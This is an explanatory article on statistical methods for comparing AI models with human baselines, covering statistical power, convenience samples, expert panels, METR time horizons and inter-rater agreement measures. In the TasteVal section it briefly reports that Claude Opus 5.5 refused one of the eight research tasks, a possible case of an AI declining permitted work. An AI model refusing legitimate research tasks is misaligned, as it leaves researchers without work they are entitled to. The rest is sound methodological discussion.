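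*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios. It measured how much a change of context, such as an appeal to emotion, shifted moral judgments, and combined everyone's answers into those of a single "survey respondent". It then correlated the human shifts with each model's shifts across the scenarios, so the sample size for each correlation is 20, however many people took part. With 20 scenarios, a study has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.6 or higher. More participants would have made the human value for each scenario more accurate, but the study would still often have failed to detect a true correlation of 0.4.

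In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) used a larger baseline of 40 native speakers in each of 12 languages, and ran three models 40 times per language. Each person or run answered 40 short comprehension questions three times, plus some attention checks. People did significantly better than the models in 34 of 36 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish (p = 0.43) and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian (p = 0.90), where the paper describes the models' accuracy as comparable to people's.

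For Spanish, the reported standard error implies that people's odds of a correct answer could be anywhere from 4% lower to 43% higher than GPT-4o's. If people get 95% right, GPT-4o would get between about 93% and just over 95%. This fairly narrow range is stronger evidence of similarity than the p-value alone.

The range is probably too narrow, however. The analysis estimated a single spread from 480 people and 1,440 model runs together. If people differ from one another more than runs do, this pooled estimate understates the uncertainty in the human average. The analysis also ignored how much the gap between people and a model varies from question to question, so the range applies only to these 40 questions.

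### What 10, 40 or 172 people can detect

The evidence does not show how often published comparisons are underpowered, so readers need to judge each study by the smallest difference it could detect. The table shows this minimum detectable effect for three sample sizes, with 80% power and a 5% significance level. The sample of 40 is one language group in the study by Moskvina and colleagues. The sample of ten comes from *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten NLP practitioners to judge whether a search tool had found relevant test questions. The sample of 172 comes from a study of strategic games, described below.

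| People | Compared with a model's fixed score | The same in points, if people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 | Compared with an equally large and equally varied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 standard deviations | 12.0 points | 1.32 standard deviations |
| 40 | 0.45 | 5.4 points | 0.63 |
| 172 | 0.21 | 2.6 points | 0.30 |

The first two columns of results apply to a model whose score hardly changes between runs. The last column applies to a comparison with a second group of people, or with model runs that are as numerous as the people and vary as much. All the figures are for a fixed set of questions, so a claim about questions in general would need a larger difference.

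With ten people whose scores vary this much, a comparison has a good chance of finding no significant difference even if the model is 10 points better or worse than the average person. In one part of *BenchBrowser*, ten practitioners gave 2,460 judgments, but an estimate of how practitioners in general would judge the tool still depends on ten people. That study was not a human baseline, and ten people may be enough to check whether the search results are broadly relevant, as it set out to do.

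A study with a baseline of 40 people can detect differences that researchers conventionally call medium, and one with 172 can detect nearly all but the small ones. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. A 5-point gap may not matter for a chatbot that suggests films but could matter a great deal for one that recognizes signs of a medical emergency.

### Power analyses that assume a large effect

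The reliability of a power analysis done in advance depends on the difference it assumes. Unlike almost every paper in the audits, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains its sample sizes in detail. It studied mentalization, the ability to infer other people's beliefs and intentions and act on them, by having people and language models play two games against computer opponents.

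In the inspection game, each player plays an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. Good players anticipate how the employer will react to their earlier choices. In rock-paper-scissors, players faced opponents that reasoned at three levels of sophistication. After exclusions, the performance analysis covered 67 people in the inspection game and 172 in rock-paper-scissors.

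Sohail and colleagues planned these comparisons using a common convention for effect sizes, which calls a difference between two groups small if it is 0.2 standard deviations, medium if it is 0.5 and large if it is 0.8. For several groups, a related measure called f divides the standard deviation of the group averages by the standard deviation within groups, and an f of 0.40 counts as large. Sohail and colleagues assumed large effects between people and models in both games. On that assumption, they needed 36 participants per group in the inspection game and only 13 in rock-paper-scissors.

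Whether a comparison counts as underpowered depends largely on whether the expected effect is labelled large, medium or small. To compare two groups with 80% power at the 5% level, a study needs 26 participants per group for a large effect, 64 for a medium one and 394 for a small one. The task and the model affect this calculation only through the expected effect size, so researchers can justify a much smaller sample by assuming a large effect.

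Even the figure of 13 depends on a second assumption. A standard calculation gives 13 if every participant provides three moderately correlated scores, one for each opponent. People played all three opponents, but each model run played only one. Elsewhere in the paper, a comparison of four groups with the same assumed effect requires 19 participants per group.

The study still had enough participants by its own standard, since its samples were much larger than the plan required. But the plan assumed a large effect, which is a weakness when the difference turns out to be smaller. In the inspection game, five of the seven model versions earned significantly less than people, by 1.04 to 6.40 standard deviations, so for those five the assumption was correct and even cautious.

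The other two versions scored close to people. GPT-5 earned 0.26 standard deviations less than people did (95% confidence interval from 0.57 less to 0.05 more), which the paper reports as not a significant difference. GPT-4.1, when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, earned 0.31 standard deviations more than people did (interval from 0.06 less to 0.68 more). Both intervals include zero, but they also include a medium-sized difference.

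The study compared 67 people with 100 runs of GPT-5, using a strict significance level of 0.7% to allow for seven comparisons. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.56 standard deviations. The test had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a medium difference and less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a small one. The study could therefore show that some models play much worse than people, but it could provide only weak evidence that GPT-5 plays equally well.

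A comparison is likely to be underpowered whenever researchers plan for a large effect and then find a small one. Almost any sample is enough to distinguish a model from people when the two are very different. Claims of similarity concern the other models, which differ from people by less than the study was designed to detect. Researchers would do better to plan for the smallest difference that would change the conclusion, even if they expect a larger one.

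### Power calculated after the fact

Some researchers calculate power only after seeing the results, and treat the observed difference as the true one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a recent example. In that study, people rated labels that either an automated process or humans had written for concepts inside a language model. In the paper's simulation, power "for the observed contrast" was above 99% with about 20 fully rated concepts, and practically 100% with the number the study used. The paper concludes that the study is well powered for the overall comparison.

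Calculating power from the observed difference adds no information to the p-value, because both depend only on how many standard errors that difference is from zero. If it is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the p-value is 0.05. If that is also the true difference and the researchers repeat the study many times, half the new results will be larger than 1.96 standard errors, so the calculated power is 50%. Any p-value can be converted to a power figure in the same way, whatever the sample size.

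| p-value of the study | Power calculated from the observed difference |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |

In a simple test like this one, calculated power is always at least 50% when the result is significant and below 50% when it is not. High power after a significant result is therefore not independent evidence of a good study. Card and colleagues warn that finding a significant difference does not show that an experiment had high power. Low power after a nonsignificant result is equally uninformative, because a study of 10,000 people would have the same calculated power as a study of ten if their p-values were the same.

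Power calculated from the observed difference also varies widely between repetitions of the same study. If a study's true power is 40%, as it was for detecting a 5-point difference with five students, the calculated power would typically fall anywhere between 5% and 96%. It is highest when chance has exaggerated the difference.

Using early results to plan a larger study is more defensible, but it has some of the same weakness. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, after which researchers put the observed margin into the formula. In one example, 56% of 50 judgments favor one model, so the margin is 0.06 and the required sample is 731 judgments. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. Fewer than 70 judgments would be enough if the true figure is 70%, and there is no difference to detect if it is 50%. Researchers can identify a very large difference with a pilot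 this small, but they cannot reliably use it to determine whether they need 100 judgments or several thousand.

After a study is finished, a power calculation is informative only if the gap it assumes was chosen independently of the data. A confidence interval is more useful for interpreting the result because it shows the range of differences compatible with the data, which a single power figure cannot. For GPT-5 in the inspection game, that range includes both no difference from people and a disadvantage of more than half a standard deviation.

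## Convenience samples and small panels of experts

The intervals given so far, including the one for GPT-5 in the inspection game, describe random error, which comes from the luck of who happened to take part. Adding people from the same source reduces it. Selection bias arises when the people researchers can reach would answer differently from those they cannot, and adding people from the same source leaves it as large as before. A convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, is especially open to it. Its size depends on two quantities:

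**Selection bias = share of the population that recruitment misses × (average of the people it reaches − average of the people it misses)**

Suppose a claim is about all adults in a country, but the researchers recruit only university graduates. Graduates make up 40% of adults and average 80% on the test, while everyone else averages 70%. The average for all adults is therefore 74%, and a sample of graduates overestimates it by 6 points on average (0.6 × 10). The table shows the effect of recruiting more graduates, assuming their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points.

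| Graduates in the sample | Typical 95% confidence interval | Studies whose interval contains the true 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% to 95% | About 85 in 100 |
| 20 | 74.4% to 85.6% | 44 in 100 |
| 100 | 77.6% to 82.4% | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 79.3% to 80.7% | Practically none |

The confidence interval from five graduates is so wide that it usually includes the average adult's score, while the interval from 100 graduates is narrow and almost always excludes it. A model that scores 77% is better than the average adult, yet about seven in ten studies of 100 graduates would find it significantly worse than "humans". An estimate from five adults drawn at random from the whole country would have a standard error of 5.8 points, so on average it would be slightly closer to the average adult's score than an estimate from a million graduates.

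More than two million people returned ballots in the *Literary Digest* poll before the American presidential election of 1936, so the random error was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The magazine predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose, but he won about 61% of the vote.

Researchers can correct for a trait they have recorded. If 20 of 100 participants had no degree, weighting each group by its share of the population would remove the bias due to education, though it would raise the standard error from about 1.3 to 1.7 points. Weighting cannot help if the sample contains nobody from a group, and it may do nothing about unrecorded traits, such as enjoying tests.

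### Where participants come from

Most human baselines draw on one of four sources. The table gives tendencies, and any particular sample may differ.

| Source | Age, culture and education | Motivation and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and their colleagues | Highly educated, from one workplace | Want the project to succeed, and may know the items or the scoring |
| Students | Mostly young adults at one university | Work for course credit or a small payment, and have taken many tests |
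| Prolific and similar websites for paid studies | More varied in age and country, but all online and willing to sign up | Earn more per hour by working fast, and may have met similar tasks before |
| Professional networks | Specialists, often from the organizers' own circles | Take part out of interest or as a favor, with practice in the field |

These traits cause bias only if they also affect the answers. Colleagues may be an adequate sample for judging which of two lines is longer but a poor one for judging whether a joke is offensive.

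*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew part of its human baseline from the researchers' coworkers. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed themselves on software tasks that take less than a minute, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. The team wrote 71 of these tasks and dropped the ones that more than one person failed, which left 66. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, but dropping tasks this way made a high success rate more likely.

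### Two samples and the populations they could represent

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 47 people from professional and academic networks. They rated how faithfully answers from ten AI models matched reference answers by experts, and did not take a test themselves. Each person rated every model on 62 questions, for a total of 620 judgments per person and 29,140 in all.

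The paper describes these people as geographically diverse, and they came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, but they were much alike in other ways. All were between 25 and 48, with a median age of 29, and had a background in science, technology or a related profession. All had used at least two commercial AI systems, and 36 of the 47 used them 40 to 65 times a week. They each worked about 60 hours without pay, which few people would agree to do.

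Before starting, each participant also had to agree with expert ratings on at least 80% of practice items. This makes ratings more consistent but removes some of the disagreement found among ordinary users. The sample could represent young, technically educated professionals who use AI heavily and have learned a particular scoring guide, but it is weak evidence of how the public would judge the same answers.

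Aledhari and colleagues justified the size of their study with a power calculation that counts the 62 questions as the sample. That calculation applies to other questions of the same kind and is little help in predicting how 47 different people would rate. One participant gave the ratings furthest from the experts' references in 68.4% of cases. Such a person has 2% of the weight in a group of 47 but would have 20% in a group of five.

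For their language study, Moskvina and colleagues recruited 40 native speakers of each of 12 languages through Prolific. These participants could represent adults who speak the language, have internet access and take paid studies online. It is more plausible that the result extends to all native speakers than it would be for a study of opinions, because the questions were short and most people got nearly all of them right, with average accuracy between 94% and 98% in every language. But people who read little or rarely use a computer might do worse, and Prolific samples tend to miss them.

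The comparison depended heavily on which speakers the researchers tested. GPT-4o was right about 94% of the time in Spanish, against 95% for people, but only 59% of the time in Japanese, against 98%. A study of only one of these groups would have found either near parity or a large gap, depending on the language. Nearly all of the variation between languages was in the model's accuracy. Translators adapted the questions to each language, so differences in wording may also have contributed.

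### Exclusions, effort and answers from AI

Exclusion rules change which people a sample represents. Moskvina and colleagues removed and replaced 39 people, about one for every 12 in the final sample, who did not finish the task, failed attention checks, or had response times under one second or over one minute. If those 39 had guessed at random on the yes-or-no questions while the rest scored 95%, keeping them would have lowered the average to about 92%. Removing them is reasonable if the claim is about people who pay attention, but less so if it is about whether a model could replace the workers an employer would get.

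Some participants may ask an AI system for the answers. If people would score 70% alone, the model scores 90%, and a quarter of participants copy from a similar model, the "human" average becomes 75%. Copying of this kind always narrows the gap, which makes the model and people look more evenly matched than they are, and a larger sample does not correct it. Time limits only partly prevent copying, since a person could paste a two-sentence question into a chatbot and reply within a minute.

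For many of the longer tasks in their study, Kwa and colleagues recorded participants' screens and audio and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. But participants could use AI on a set of eight-hour research tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores. Such a baseline measures people with AI assistance rather than people alone, though that may be the right comparison for some purposes.

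Payment also affects effort. The contractors who attempted the longer tasks earned bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than others. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the bonuses encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Their success rate therefore understates what motivated professionals could do.

### The average, the best and a percentile

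Experts are scarce and expensive, so expert baselines are usually small. Researchers may compare a model with the average expert on the panel, the best one, or a percentile of all experts. Only the best-expert standard changes as the panel grows, because the best score tends to rise with every person added. A larger panel estimates the average more precisely but doesn't tend to raise or lower it.

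The table shows how fast it rises for experts drawn at random from a population whose scores follow a bell curve.

| Experts on the panel | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average | Share of all experts whom the best one beats, on average | 95% range for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% | 29% to 99% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% | 48% to 99% |
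| 24 | 1.95 | 96% | 86% to 99.9% |

Suppose experts average 60% on a test with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a model scores 78%, which is better than 93% of experts. The best of five experts would score about 74% on average, so the model would probably beat all five. The best of 24 would score about 83% on average, so the model would probably lose to at least one of them. A claim that a model beat the best expert tested therefore means little unless the paper also gives the number of experts tested.

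A small panel also gives a poor estimate of a high percentile. A random panel of 24 has a 29% chance of containing nobody from the top 5% of experts, and a random panel of three has an 86% chance. The percentiles in the table do not apply to a convenience sample, which may contain only people from the same few institutions.

### A comparison with the best of about three experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments in AI research and draw conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks. The model or human expert describes each experiment, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Everyone uses the same agent, so that programming skill doesn't decide the result. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

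The baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They made 24 attempts spread over eight tasks, with at least two attempts per task and three on average. The standard on each task is therefore the best of about three experts rather than the best of 24. According to the table above, the best of three would beat 75% of similar experts on average.

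Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time. It refused one of the eight tasks and made six attempts at each of the other seven. The multiplier averages over those attempts, so it compares a typical model run with the best human result. The lead over a typical expert would presumably be larger.

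How much larger depends on how widely experts differ. Jaffe and Sherburn report large variation in human performance but give no standard deviation for the experts' efficiency. If, for illustration, an expert one standard deviation above the average needed half the computing time of an average one, Opus 5.5 would be about 4.1 times as efficient as the average expert and 2.3 times as efficient as the best of three. It would be only about 1.1 times as efficient as the best of 24 on each task.

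The interval from 1.15 to 4.37 comes from resampling the tasks and the model's runs, with the human results held fixed. It still captures some of the luck in recruitment, because each task had its own experts and an unusually strong or weak group on one task shows up as variation between tasks. It does not capture anything that affects every task in the same direction, such as a recruitment method that missed the most capable researchers. The figure for Opus 5.5 is based on only seven tasks, so the interval is also a rough estimate of the variation it does capture.

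Jaffe and Sherburn tried hard to get good work from the experts. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before the attempt, and the median expert then worked for 67 hours. They barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Even so, the experts were new to the setup. An automated monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly for being too vague. With practice, the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time. Rejections did not use any of the computing budget, so the paper does not treat them as clear evidence that the setup held people back.

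The panel was small because human attempts were expensive. Each one cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The 24 human attempts therefore cost about $219,000, and having 40 experts attempt every task would have cost $2.9 million.

### The people behind METR's task lengths

METR uses human data differently, to measure how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes successfully half the time. Errors in the human times therefore make every model's horizon wrong.

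The original measurements by Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. One person could attempt many tasks, so this is not a count of people. Human times were available for 148 of the 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the rest. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Most task lengths are averages over successful attempts only. This tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because it leaves out people who worked for hours and failed.

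Long tasks now matter most because the strongest models succeed at nearly all the short ones, but long tasks also have the least human data. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

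In March, METR (2026) examined how noisy the human times are. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. A single attempt at a four-hour task could thus easily take 80 minutes or 12 hours. Averaging four attempts would reduce the factor of three to about 1.7.

The published confidence intervals do not include this noise. Many of the tasks that appear longest do so partly because their times came out too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but the analysis could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Counting only successful attempts causes an error in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which error is larger.

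More attempts by the same kind of people would reduce the noise, but the times would still only show how long that kind of person takes. The contractors were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities, but they were new to the projects they worked on. To check how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, including one repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

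The AI models' success rates on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. For example, maintainers needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, a contractor needed more than an hour and a half, and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. The models resembled skilled newcomers more than experienced insiders, though the evidence comes from only a handful of problems. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

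### Reporting standards and the case for a small panel

Readers can judge such baselines only if reports describe the people in them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The standard has a minimum level and a level for full credit.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
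|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How they were found, and likely biases, such as all coming from one research group |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems, such as poor motivation |
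| No human baseline | A reason, and another point of comparison | Details that support the reason, and the limits of the comparison |

The standard grades how clearly a report describes a test, not how good the test is. It advises developers to choose sample sizes by a power calculation if possible, but a report on three experts could earn full credit. In an invented example from the standard, fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. From these details, a reader can work out that the experts' scores have a standard deviation of about 19 points, so a panel of this size would have 80% power only for differences of about 14 points or more.

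In tests of dangerous abilities, a human baseline that is too high is as misleading as one that is too low. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated experts would make a model look more dangerous than it is. By the same reasoning, comparing the model with the best member of a large panel could make it look safer than it is, because the model might do worse than that person but still outperform most specialists.

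Small panels are defensible because a score is hard to interpret with nothing to compare it to. Suppose three experts score 30%, 35% and 42% on a test and a model scores 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' average is wide, from 21% to 51%, but the model is far above it. The panel would be of little use if the model had scored 45%, which is inside the interval. A single person is enough for some purposes. Kwa and colleagues, for example, had people complete every task at least once to confirm that it was possible.

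*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the use of imperfect human data on similar grounds. METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, but on many of the longest tasks people succeeded less than half the time. The post argues that comparing models with these people, even though they had weak incentives, is probably a better guide to progress than requiring the same success rate from models at every task length.

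The weakness of this approach is that the answer can depend heavily on how hard people tried. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers a horizon defined as the task length at which a model's success rate crosses that of people. When the two rates fall at similar speeds as tasks get longer, a small change in either can move the crossing point a lot. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which models reach human level moved much less, from early to late 2026.

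## Measuring agreement between human raters

When a comparison of AI with people has no answer key, human raters provide the standard, and their disagreements make that standard uncertain. Researchers therefore report inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different raters give the same or consistent judgments of the same items.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can make raters look more consistent than they are, because they would agree on some items even if they answered without looking at them.

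| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| A: harmless | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their overall share of "harmful" answers but gave them at random. Both would say "harmful" 0.45 × 0.35 = 15.75% of the time and "harmless" 0.55 × 0.65 = 35.75% of the time, so they would agree 51.5% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515), or 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

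Three other statistics follow the same idea:

- **Fleiss's kappa** covers three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on an item, averaged over items, and chance agreement comes from everyone's pooled answers. Different people may rate different items if every item gets the same number of ratings.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can treat 1 against 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 against 5.
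- **Gwet's AC1** uses the kappa formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no answers the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers, so it shrinks when one answer dominates.

For the 100 replies, alpha is 0.59 and AC1 is 0.62, so the choice between them hardly matters. The statistic still needs to fit the study design. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters on every item, which few evaluations of AI agents have. In a hand-picked set of 55 papers on such evaluations, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

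### When one answer dominates

In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote test questions and two people checked a sample for fatal flaws. On the 146 questions that both labelled, they agreed 97.3% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32. Five questions were flagged by at least one of them, so they must have both flagged one question, disagreed on four, and both passed the other 141.

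| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both raters found a fatal flaw | 1 |
| Only one rater did | 4 |
| Neither did | 141 |

The raters gave 292 labels, six of which were "flaw". Two labels drawn at random from the 292 would differ 4.04% of the time (2 × 6/292 × 286/291). The raters differed on 4 of 146 questions, or 2.74%, so alpha is 1 − 2.74/4.04 = 0.32. When almost every answer is "no flaw", chance produces about 96% agreement, so the observed 97.3% is only a small improvement. If half the questions had been flawed, the same 97.3% would have given a kappa of about 0.95.

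AC1 for the same table is 0.97. Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. Anyone who wants to know how common flaws are can be fairly confident that these raters consider them rare, since both flagged 0.7% of the questions and at least one flagged 3.4%. But anyone who wants to delete the flawed questions needs to know which they are, and the two raters agreed on only one of five, which can't be seen from the AC1 of 0.97.

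The 0.32 is also a very rough estimate. If one rater had missed the single flaw they both found, alpha would have been −0.01, and if they had agreed on one more flaw, it would have been 0.56. The same raters also scored the questions from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and alpha for ambiguity was −0.88, close to the lowest value possible for two raters. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low values to differences in calibration and ceiling effects. Two raters who read the scale in opposite directions would also produce an alpha near −0.88.

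Kappa is zero when one side gives the same answer every time, because observed and chance agreement then both equal the share of cases in which the other side gives that answer. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of privacy in AI systems that several people share, compared its labels with human judgments about who may see a piece of information. For some questions, a fixed rule always assigned the label "visible". People agreed with the label in 83.6% of these cases, but kappa is 0.

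The zero kappa is somewhat informative, although Gupta and colleagues call it an artifact. People judged 16.4% of these cases to be hidden and agreed with one another about which ones (κ = 0.79), but the rule missed them all. A zero means very little in other studies, such as *ragR* (2026), where the two annotators differed on only one of 30 statements and kappa was 0 because one of them had approved all 30.

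*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa, since one label often dominates in safety tests. Publishing the full table of counts is better still, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from it.

### One rater or the average of several

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

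**ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(remainder))**

V(raters) measures how much raters differ in harshness. A version of the ICC that measures only consistency leaves it out, because a harsh rater can still put the items in the same order as a lenient one. If the three variances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the ICC is 0.4.

The ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. If the same raters judged a more varied set, with an item variance of 1.4, the ICC would rise to 0.7 without the raters being any more careful. Too little variation had the opposite effect in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), where four raters scored how far chatbots recognized a user's delusions. Alpha was negative for four models that never got past the first stage, even though the raters agreed about these models more than any others, because there was almost no real variation to detect.

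All of this describes a single rater. Many studies use the average of several, which is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. With k raters, the rater variance and the remainder are both divided by k, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

**Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Here r is the reliability of one rater. With r = 0.4, three raters give 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, and ten give 4/4.6 = 0.87.

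| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If all ten misread the instructions in the same way, their average will be consistent and wrong.

A paper has to make clear whether the reliability it reports is for a single rater or for the panel average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where annotators gave grades from 0 to 4, alpha was 0.571 for one annotator's grade, and the reliability of the panel average was 0.802. The Spearman-Brown formula gives almost exactly the second figure for three raters. The higher figure is right for an analysis of panel averages but would be misleading in a study that used one rating per item.

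### How uncertain the figures are

Measured agreement is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of items rated. If two raters agree on 80% of items and the two possible answers are equally common, kappa is 0.6. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.82 with 50 items, and from 0.53 to 0.67 with 500. The interval is far wider when one answer is rare. For example, resampling the 146 questions in *BenchBench* gives a range for alpha from about 0 to 0.8, because more than a third of the resampled datasets do not contain the one flaw that both raters found.

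Using few raters has a similar effect on the ICC. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for an observed ICC of 0.4 with 50 items, each rated by a different set of randomly chosen people.

| Raters per item | Interval for one rater | Interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 to 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

In most studies, however, the same two or three people rate everything, so the uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest. With three raters, the standard deviation of harshness in the whole population of raters could plausibly be from half to six times the one observed.

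Most papers calculate a confidence interval by resampling only the items, so the interval shows how agreement might vary if the same people, with the same habits and misunderstandings, rated other items. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), in which ten physicians labelled answers to 200 questions, is unusual in stating that its intervals apply only to those physicians.

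A single new rater can change measured agreement substantially. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators reached an AC1 of 0.62 on whether a text was stigmatizing. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two of them, and AC1 fell to 0.22. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Resampling the texts from the earlier round could not have predicted this drop, however many texts there were. The figures also don't show who was right, since the two experienced annotators may have learned to share a narrow definition.

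When there are at least four or five raters, researchers can recalculate agreement with each rater left out in turn. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whoever was left out, so no single annotator determined the result. This check doesn't show whether a different group of raters would agree to the same extent.

### What counts as "substantial" agreement

Papers often describe kappa using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, in which agreement is "fair" above 0.2, "moderate" above 0.4, "substantial" above 0.6 and "almost perfect" above 0.8. Caban objects that the scale comes from behavioral science and has no special authority for evaluating AI.

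The words used to describe agreement between raters can mean little. Suppose two raters each classify 95% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of items, and this stays the same if only the share of items that are truly harmful changes.

| Truly harmful items | Kappa | Landis and Koch label | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | Almost perfect | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.61 | Substantial | 0.87 |
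| 2% | 0.25 | Fair | 0.89 |

The raters are equally accurate in every row, but the label drops from "almost perfect" to "fair". AC1 rises instead and is no better a guide. It is highest in the last row, where about 72% of the items a rater calls harmful are harmless.

Sampling error also makes it hard to assign a label, since the interval for 50 items, 0.38 to 0.82, spans four of them. The same data can also pass or fail depending on whether a paper reports reliability for one rater or for an average of raters, as with the 0.571 and 0.802 above.

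Caban proposes stricter minimum values for alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and fairness, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or compliance. Linking the minimum to the consequences makes sense, but the meaning of any fixed alpha value still depends on how common each answer is. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a kappa of 0.70, chosen in advance, as an aid to interpretation and not as a universal threshold.

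High agreement between raters does not guarantee that their labels are correct. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, show that datasets above the customary thresholds for agreement can still give misleading scores, because an AI system may make the same mistakes as the raters or different ones. If labels are 90% accurate, a perfect system would score 90% against them, as would an 80% accurate system that repeated all the raters' errors.

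### Three recent checks of labels

Recent papers use very different groups of people to check labels. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models assess their own limits, describes two checks. In the first, one author compared 420 automatic labels with his own judgments and agreed with 89.8% of them. Kappa ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across six experiments. The check also revealed a fault in the software, which had misread the model's answer in 40 cases.

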